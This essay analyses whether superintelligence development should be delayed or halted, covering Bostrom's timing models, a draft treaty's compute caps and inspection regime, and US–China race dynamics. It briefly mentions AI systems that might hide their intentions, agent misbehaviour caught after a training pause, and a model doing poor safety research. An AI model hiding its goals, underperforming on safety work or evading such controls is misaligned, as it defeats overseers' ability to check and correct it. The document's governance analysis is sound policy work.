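We can apply the same formula to the experts' estimates of AI risk if we treat them as estimates of the risk of launching now. Suppose that superintelligence would end almost all deaths, and that safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year. At today's death rate, someone who counts only the living should delay as long as the risk is above about 7%. They should therefore delay if they accept Hinton's estimate of 10–20%, but not if they accept the AI researchers' median of 5%. Someone who cares about humanity's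 survival should delay as long as the risk is above 1%, so both of those estimates justify waiting, but the superforecasters' 0.38% doesn't.

People alive today also have different interests. Under the formula, a very old person with a 10% chance of dying each year should favor launching even at a 50% risk. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier.

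This line of thought was not new to him. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his 2014 book, already noted that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die. In 2003, as his paper also notes, he showed that on the impersonal view even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

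Many readers objected that Bostrom left out future generations. One commenter said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's existence on any slim chance of immortality. Another recalculated Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay before launch rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years. Even modest concern for future generations therefore removes most of the case for haste.

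Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, added that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis. But that wish could change the answer even on a person-affecting view, since living people hold it.

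Bostrom called the person-affecting view one possible component of a more plausible view, and said it is useful to study moral considerations one at a time. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. This may be true of their budgets, but few governments would accept extinction even if everyone now living were compensated first.

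Other readers criticized the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. His first model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

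Bostrom answered that the figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. This is a fair defence of the first model, but the critic pointed out that the later models also allow high risks. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

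The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, whereas a few companies could launch superintelligence on everyone's behalf. Häggström would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would give it, since most people would find it absurd to be asked to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand years of life.

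The sick have not consented to a delay, just as people have not consented to the risk of extinction. But a majority could end a delay it regretted, while nobody could reverse extinction. That supports asking people first, though it would not help those who die during the wait.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because no one controls the launch date and trying to change it may have other effects. Häggström calls the paper's narrow scope a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions others will draw from it. The charge is partly fair, because right after that disclaimer Bostrom offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson. Still, readers who cite the paper as proof that a pause is wrong claim more than Bostrom does, since under his own models, a pause is the better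 choice for many of the risks he considers.

### Could faster progress be safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress can improve humanity's chances of long-term survival, which would be a reason for speed even apart from the interests of people alive today. If a certain stage of technology carried a 1% risk of extinction each year, a society that took ten years to pass through it would face a total risk of about 10%, while one that took five years would face about 5%. If progress stopped at this stage for good, the yearly risk would continue and extinction would eventually become almost certain.

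Rising wealth strengthens the argument because richer societies can afford to give up some consumption for safety, while poor ones accept dangerous technologies whose products they badly need. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner qualify their argument in three ways that matter for AI. The argument is compatible with regulating dangerous technologies, since regulation is one of the main ways their richer society becomes safe. They assume that governments balance safety against consumption well, and bad policy could reverse the result. Their argument is also inconclusive when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it.

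The last reservation matters most here, because much of the danger of a takeover would come from creating a superintelligence. If each new model carries its own chance of disaster, building the models faster does not change the total risk, but stopping avoids the risk from those not yet built. The growth argument applies better to dangers that already exist, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. It is a good reason to keep improving vaccines and other defences during an AI pause, but a weak reason to hurry towards superintelligence.

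### What would a short pause cost?

The ordinary services lost during a pause of about a year are easier to value than a cure for ageing. Gan models the period from when AI can automate all programming to when it outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. In this model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of losing control. Both figures are estimates based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

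In one of Gan's plans, a company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops AI along the same path as before. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go on supporting safety research. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as in Gan's main estimate. Customers get nothing until the work is finished, 30 months after the start, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

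Customers lose less under a plan that devotes 7.5 months to safety research, only about 4% of the five-year value. This plan also leaves a risk of 8%, but only if safety research is as productive as the main estimate assumes. If safety research achieves nothing, a slowdown can increase the danger, because people spend longer living with dangerous models that nobody has learned to control. In that case, a rule limiting the computing power for developing new models raises the risk of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

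On these assumptions, a short pause is well worth it if safety research works even moderately well. People could lose far more if the pause never ended, because they would never get the benefits of superintelligence. A commenter argued that Bostrom's rule might lead to an endless pause. Each year there is a new population of living people, so if the model's optimal wait is three years today, it might also be three years next year and every year after that.

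The objection fails as long as safety research keeps making progress. In the simplified example, the rule is to launch when the risk falls to 20%. After a year of progress, the risk is closer to 20% and the remaining wait is a year shorter, regardless of who is alive by then. The objection holds only if something keeps changing that threshold.

Bostrom describes two ways that a delay could become endless. People often put off an unpleasant step when the day arrives. The people who decide may also always be fairly young and healthy, with good reasons to wait a few more decades, and by then others with the same reasons will have replaced them. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, but he worries more about an international body with broad discretion over the launch date. But the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would need such a body, because someone would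 have to decide when it was safe to end the halt.

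## Could a halt be enforced?

A halt works only if governments can find out who is breaking it. Otherwise, careful developers will stop while careless ones continue in secret. The most detailed plan for catching violators is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They believed it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make it less effective. They repeated the warning when they republished the plan in conference proceedings in July 2026.

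### Why do enforcement plans start with chips?

AI development needs algorithms, data, skilled people and computing power. Algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them, and anyone who has a data set or a finished model can easily copy it. Computing power is easier to control because it depends on chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship and supply with electricity.

The draft measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025 and draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. *The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 such chips to train. At the upper end, the chips alone would cost about $3 billion and draw 70 megawatts. A site that size needs large transmission lines, which are visible in satellite images.

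Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, estimates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, though he calls this figure speculative. Inspectors at those factories could count every chip that leaves, and could tell an AI chip from a phone chip by its large, fast memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying tables of numbers.

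China is building its own chip supply chain, so the number of factories to watch will probably grow. But a chip factory is one of the most complex industrial projects in the world, and nobody could build one unnoticed in a few months.

### What would the draft agreement do?

The agreement would create an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body to coordinate inspections. Its central rule is the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training a new model. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and the code could use only techniques on an approved list. One American and one Chinese inspector would then have to approve the run in writing at the data centre.

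Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can recall those with open weights. Governments can at most stop people from improving them much. The technical body could make exceptions to the limits, such as for self-driving cars and medical technology.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training. Training compute is a rough substitute that inspectors can calculate in advance.

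To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a site open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction, because someone might otherwise report it as broken and repair it later. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

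Inspectors must also know what the chips are doing, because the same chip can run an existing model, which the agreement allows, or help train a new one. One way to distinguish these uses is to measure how much the chips communicate. In a large training run, groups of chips process different batches of data and exchange corrections to the model's weights after each step. Chips that only run a model exchange far less data. Slow cables between the groups would therefore make large training runs impractical while ordinary services kept working. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an owner's declared work and check that the results matched. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

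The last part of the agreement would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still develop AI for specific uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

Some of the tools for enforcing a halt are ready, but others barely exist. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. It gave its lowest rating, which means that even working prototypes are lacking, to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would rely on such hardware for many of its functions, including tamper-proof caps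 on computation. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop. Until then, enforcement would depend on inspectors, cameras and low-bandwidth cables.

Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler plan, to stop making AI chips altogether. A rival country could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had shut down, without learning how existing chips are used. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power will grow a hundredfold by 2030, so an early stop would prevent most of that growth. The longer governments waited, the less growth a stop would prevent. It would also deprive people of the useful services that new chips could run, and existing chips could still train new models unless governments monitored them too.

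### How much could someone do with 16 chips?

The agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so it matters what their owners could do with them. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, and a well-run training job uses roughly half of that capacity. Sixteen chips therefore deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At this speed, the cluster needs about 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks, to reach 10²² FLOP. It needs a hundred times as long, about four years, to reach 10²⁴. The owner could easily train a model that requires permission without getting it, but would have to run the cluster for four years to train one that the agreement bans.

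Developers can roughly double the speed by using less precise numbers, stored in 8 bits instead of 16. Scher and colleagues assume this faster method, which gives times of about one week and two years. The limit on post-training, the further training of existing models, is easier to break. Sixteen chips could exceed 10²³ FLOP in about five months at the slower speed, or half that at the faster one. This weakness in the limit is significant because post-training now adds so much to a model.

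Larger clusters would be dangerous sooner, so the plan is to find them first. The table gives the schedule, assuming the faster method.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for finding clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 1,000 or 100 chips, the deadline for finding them comes just before they could finish a banned run. The deadline is much later for clusters slightly below these sizes. A cluster of 900 chips could finish a banned run in 13 days, but governments would have until day 100 to find it.

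Such a run would not be a catastrophe in itself, since many existing models used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is more worrying, but it would take the same 900 chips about three and a half years. A cluster of 10,000 chips could do it in four months, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The agreement is therefore most effective against the largest training runs, which are also the most dangerous with today's methods.

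### How quickly would the limits go out of date?

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models. This progress is fast, but researchers disagree about how fast. Peter Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 for the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, or 100 times the agreement's limit. If the requirement falls by a factor of *a* each year, the model fits under the limit after

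ln 100 / ln *a* years

This comes to 4.2 years if *a* is 3, and 1.1 years if *a* is 60. After twice that time (8.4 or 2.2 years), training the model would take only 10²² FLOP, which someone could do in two weeks on 16 chips without anyone's permission.

Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that any fixed limit will become outdated, and suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly. The panel could lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier results on a broad set of tests with less compute. The draft agreement lets the head of the technical body change a limit immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the change needs the executive council's approval.

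A lower limit helps at sites that inspectors already monitor. Governments would have to keep reducing the permitted cluster size to get the same protection from unmonitored clusters. Even if the computing requirement fell only threefold each year, the limit would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three, when enforcement would have to cover ordinary computers.

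This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". If a research ban slowed progress so that the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a hypothetical figure, the dangerous model could be trained with under 10²⁴ FLOP after 11 years instead of four. The ban would also reduce the chance of a sudden breakthrough like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

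Governments might be able to enforce a ban on certain AI research at first, because few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose research comes close to the forbidden kind. It would be hard to recruit many of these people for a secret project without anyone noticing. But a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop an entirely new approach to AI unobserved. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

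AI systems that do research make this weakness worse, because inspectors can learn little from human researchers about what thousands of copies of a model are working on. When Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement in 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That judgement is harder to defend now that Claude leads part of Anthropic's model research. Inspectors might now have to check what people ask existing models to do, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Checking how models are used would be technically harder and much more intrusive than checking for training.

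### Smuggled chips, scattered clusters and secret projects

Inspectors can't check chips they don't know about. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Peter Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which the co-founder of a technology company was charged with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At $30,000 each, that would be roughly 80,000 H100s. Smuggled chips may leave no sales records, which are one of the best ways to trace other chips.

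A halt could fail even if governments found most of these chips, because the danger depends on how many are still missing, not their share. Ten thousand chips would be only 1% to 10% of the estimated number smuggled, but in one cluster they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. They would draw seven megawatts, which might reveal them. The smugglers could avoid this by dividing the chips among many sites, but they would then have to train the model over slow connections.

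Training of this kind, called distributed training, is improving. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet, on computers whose owners did not have to trust one another. Suppose someone linked 100 clusters of 16 chips, at a cost of about $50 million. If the slow connections caused no delays, the clusters could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks, but they would need four years to reach 10²⁶. The draft agreement treats chips that work together as a single cluster, so linking them would be illegal, but each site on its own would look legal.

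Barnett suggests that governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, as the draft agreement already does, or reduce the number of chips allowed in each. Barnett also suggests that internet providers could look for the regular exchanges of data that distributed training produces, though a skilled operator might disguise them. Advances in distributed training would also make slow cables less effective at preventing training at declared sites. This research therefore threatens two of the agreement's main safeguards, and companies and smaller groups continue to publish it.

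In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power in countries without a pause. The draft would close this route within member countries, because inspectors would monitor rented chips like any others. It would also stop members from selling AI chips to non-members. But a non-member with a large stock of chips could still rent them to anyone.

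A government that wanted to cheat would have more options than a smuggler. It could stockpile chips before the agreement took effect, hide them on a military base, and obstruct its own police. Other countries would look for large sites by satellite and could ask to visit places with unusually high electricity use, such as aluminium smelters. They would also depend on whistleblowers among the builders, technicians and researchers that a secret data centre needs. The draft offers whistleblowers asylum.

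Under the draft agreement, a country that suspects another of hiding a site can request an inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of approval. But the executive council has to approve the request unanimously, and the United States and China both sit on it, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and both countries would go on using their own spies and satellites. The rule is still a weakness, and an odd one for an agreement whose main purpose is to reassure these two countries about each other.

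Even an honest government might struggle to prove it was complying. Armed forces have legitimate reasons to keep foreigners out of their computer centres, and Barnett notes the same problem with classified research programmes. The draft would allow less physical access at sensitive sites in exchange for more automated monitoring. This compromise may be necessary, but it makes the monitoring weakest where a secret state project is most likely to be.

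### What could governments never undo?

*The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's rating | Development |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI that need much less training compute, or large gains from running models longer; creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of AI that can survive without human help |
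| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; a wider spread of AI development or a conflict between major powers |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspections; lack of credible penalties |

Most political obstacles to a halt are reversible. A government that refuses inspections this year may accept them next year, perhaps after a frightening accident. But nobody can withdraw an algorithm once thousands of people have learned it. Governments could therefore lose the ability to stop AI before they become willing to do so.

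Creating a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo, even if its developer never releases it. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions along the way. A company alarmed by its own model could delete every copy and still have no way to prove this to a rival government. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, so a thief could carry them away on a small drive.

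Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a one-terabyte model. If a catastrophically dangerous model were no larger than that, governments would have to monitor even the clusters that the draft agreement exempts.

Barnett's broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can do direct harm on a huge scale, substantially help to build one that can, or be modified to do either. Given how much AI research AI already does, the world may be close to building a model that meets this definition, though nobody can say exactly how close. Barnett acknowledges that there are no clear points of no return and that people may recognise one only after passing it.

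He concludes that governments should act early. His argument is convincing for his more modest proposals, such as tracking chips and funding monitoring research, which cost little and keep a later halt possible. It is weaker as a case for starting the halt itself. The case for stopping now has to rest on what current models do, because nobody knew where the line was in 2020 either, and ignorance alone would have justified a halt then.

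### Would enforcement lead to tyranny?

If a halt becomes harder to enforce each year, governments may demand more power to maintain it. Belrose feared that this could end in tyranny, and considers permanent global tyranny an existential catastrophe in its own right.

Matthew Barnett (2023) gives the argument in more detail in *The possibility of an indefinite pause*. He expects governments to keep extending any pause that requires proof of safety, because nobody can prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. Meanwhile, training becomes cheaper. He cites an estimate of the human brain's computing power which suggests that people could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount as the draft agreement's limit. That much computation cost around $1 million in 2023, and the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even a ban that made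 hardware eleven times as expensive would therefore lose its effect within about a decade if chips kept improving.

Better algorithms would lower the cost further, and many of them come from small experiments and published papers. To stop this progress, governments would have to police what people now regard as free speech. They would also have to keep every country from breaking the halt, even though a country that built advanced AI could become enormously rich. Matthew Barnett compares this with tax havens, which survive because they profit from refusing to cooperate with other countries. He concludes that only a global police state could plausibly maintain a halt for more than a few decades, but admits that this is uncertain.

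To show what such a state might look like, he quotes a scenario by Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones. The tag constantly sends recordings to computers, which alert officers to anything suspicious. Matthew Barnett fears that the damage would last after the halt ended, just as communist rule still influences how people vote in eastern Germany.

Most of the monitoring under the draft agreement would take place in data centres. The agreement exempts home computers, and very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. Governments already watch dangerous industries closely without watching everyone. Two government inspectors work permanently at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless an inspector is present. These inspections take away some commercial privacy, but only from people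 in the industries concerned.

AI chips have far more uses than nuclear fuel, so controlling them affects more businesses. The restrictions on research would also reduce people's freedom, since governments could punish them for teaching or publishing forbidden methods and would track where some researchers work. This would affect thousands of people at first, and perhaps tens of thousands if governments included everyone who attends the main AI conferences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, transparency and international control to limit the danger.

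In a comment on Matthew Barnett's essay, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. The pause would then fail without producing a tyranny, and might still have gained useful time. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so totalitarian government is not far-fetched. His figure shows that tyranny is common. But those governments arose for other reasons, and most of them control only one country, so the figure is not evidence that a limit on data centres would cause tyranny.

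His argument about time is stronger, and Scher and colleagues accept much of it. They write that home computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithmic progress continued, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so would be morally undesirable. Barnett and colleagues likewise exempt home computers only while dangerous AI needs much more computing power than those machines have. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a research ban could hold well enough to keep home computers from becoming dangerous.

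A halt of a few years would not need mass surveillance if governments began it before dangerous models were in circulation, because dangerous training would still require large clusters. A halt of several decades would depend on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the agreement to verify. If the ban failed, governments would have to choose between ending the halt and searching people's homes. They could reduce the danger of tyranny by ruling out searches in the agreement, but the halt might then end before anyone had solved alignment.

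## Would rival countries and companies stop too?

Inspectors can enforce a halt only in countries that agree to one, and many critics doubt that rivals would agree. They argue that no government will stop because each knows that a country that stops alone falls behind. A simple game with two countries shows when this argument holds.

### The race as a game

In this game, two countries each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to stop. The numbers are invented to show how the game works. Both countries lose 100 points if there is a catastrophe, whoever causes it. A country that races alone gains 5 points from its lead, and the other loses 4. If both race, neither gets ahead, and the risk of catastrophe is 2 percentage points higher than if only one did.

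If one racer carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, a country that races alone can expect

5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 points

The table gives one country's result in each case.

| What happens | One racer carries a 2% risk | One racer carries a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the other stops | 3 | −5 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −4 | −12 |
| It stops and the other races | −6 | −14 |

At a 2% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It scores 3 instead of 0 if the other stops, and −4 instead of −6 if the other races. Both therefore race and score −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Munster saw among AI companies. A promise alone would not hold, but a treaty could if breaking it brought a penalty, such as sanctions, worth more than 3 points.

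At a 10% risk, a country that races alone loses 5 points, so neither wants to race if the other has stopped. But each would still race if the other did, because it would lose 12 points by racing and 14 by stopping. A treaty can now hold without any penalty, provided each side is confident enough that the other will keep it.

The required confidence depends on the danger. Let *p* be the risk from one racer in percent, and *c* the chance that the other country stops. If the other country stops, stopping too saves *p* − 5 points. If it races, stopping costs 2 points. For any risk above 5%, stopping is therefore the better choice when

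*c* > 2 / (*p* − 3)

This comes to 29% for a risk of 10%, and 67% for a risk of 6%. A government that thinks AI is extremely dangerous should stop even if it doubts that its rival will, while one that is only moderately worried needs good verification first.

For two rival governments to stop, both have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 2%, it will race to develop AI, and the other will then race too, even if it puts the risk at 10%.

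*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that whether a country races depends on what it believes about the risk. It concedes that a country might race if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. In the game, 5% is exactly where racing alone stops being worthwhile. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the true risk is so high that no leader who understood it would race, just as North Korea has built nuclear weapons but not used them. Their argument is sound for leaders who share their view, but few do, and experts' estimates of the risk differ so widely that no government has to adopt it.

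The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. Suppose it adds 5 points instead of 2, because close rivals skip safety tests to stay ahead. Joining the race then exposes a country to 5 more points of danger and spares it only 4, so it should stay out even if the other country races. Someone who thinks competition is a main source of the danger therefore has a reason to favor stopping alone.

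Real governments also make this choice more than once. A country that stops and then catches its rival cheating can start again, so it loses only the time before it noticed. This makes trying a halt less risky, as long as inspectors find cheating quickly.

### How much time would stopping alone buy?

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Newer measurements of the Chinese lag range from three to seven months.

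Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far the leading open-weight models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it partly reflects the timing of releases.

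The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that China's GLM-5.3 matched what closed models could do half a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. So six months is still a reasonable estimate, although the gap in general ability may be only half as long. All these figures compare released models, and American companies may have a longer lead in unreleased ones.

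An American halt might also delay further progress by longer than the current lag. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, and Chinese companies could not keep up without American chips. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese companies also rely on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, though several Chinese laboratories deny this. If they do depend on it, an American halt would leave them with nothing new to copy. They might then match existing American models in six months but take much longer to surpass them.

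Six months would be enough for some kinds of safety work. OpenAI made its agents' misbehaviour much easier to catch after pausing part of its training for two weeks. But after three months it had still not explained why GPT-6 Astra did poor work on safety research, so a unilateral pause would probably do more for security than for alignment.

Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible, to allow more time for safety.

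Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that anyone will ever use a lead in AI to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. Chinese models had lagged in test after test for a year, but Americans kept saying that China was catching up or might win. Some ways to widen the lead, such as having AI improve itself faster, also increase the danger that a slowdown is meant to reduce. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. This criticism would be much weaker if a government announced in advance how large a lead it would need before slowing down and how it would measure that lead, but none has done so.

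### Do chip controls make a slowdown easier?

The United States already tries to protect its lead by restricting exports of AI chips. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and they need a licence for it. Many avoided this limit by renting better chips in data centres abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such remote access. Beijing called the move "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

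The controls seem to work, at least for now. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases because it has fewer chips. It adds that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months if American companies also prevent distillation. Congress may go further this month. Proposals for the annual defence bill would track licensed chips and close the remaining routes through cloud services, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*.

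The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that such controls only move capability elsewhere. Within a year of an earlier tightening, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. But making a phone chip is much easier than supplying an AI industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and the sixteenfold difference in computing power suggests that the controls have slowed China considerably.

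Chip controls therefore both help and hinder advocates of restriction. If the controls lengthen the American lead, the United States could slow down for longer on its own. But they also push China to build its own supply chain, which would make a later halt harder to enforce. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, is already trying to switch to Huawei's chips. The controls also give China more reason to distrust an American proposal for a halt.

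### What have the United States and China agreed?

American and Chinese officials talk to each other about AI safety, but neither government has offered to slow down. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue, and they agreed on more details when Xi visited Washington in September. The dialogue will cover the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel.

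The agreement leaves most details open. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The commitment on military AI is much less firm. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

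The presidents did sign a written declaration that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel production and the International Criminal Court as the declaration's main subjects, but not AI.

Trump and Xi may be closer on AI than their speeches suggested. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and will not allow it. Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xi's position sounds closer to support for a treaty, but he had already dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Much of the cooperation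 he has in mind is wider access to AI. The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that he has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. This could help poorer countries, but it would also spread models that nobody can recall.

Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He may be right about China. In the game's terms, both governments are acting as if the risk were well below 5%.

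Talks between the two countries also break down easily. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an earlier AI dialogue, which began in Geneva in May 2024 and did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. That year, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Separate talks on nuclear arms began in November 2023 and ended after one meeting, when China objected to American arms transfers to Taiwan. A dispute unrelated to AI could end the new dialogue too.

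Even so, Scher and colleagues propose building up to a halt in stages, starting with measures like these, which increase transparency and confidence. A working incident channel would also give each government evidence about the danger from a source other than its own companies, and it could change the beliefs that the game depends on.

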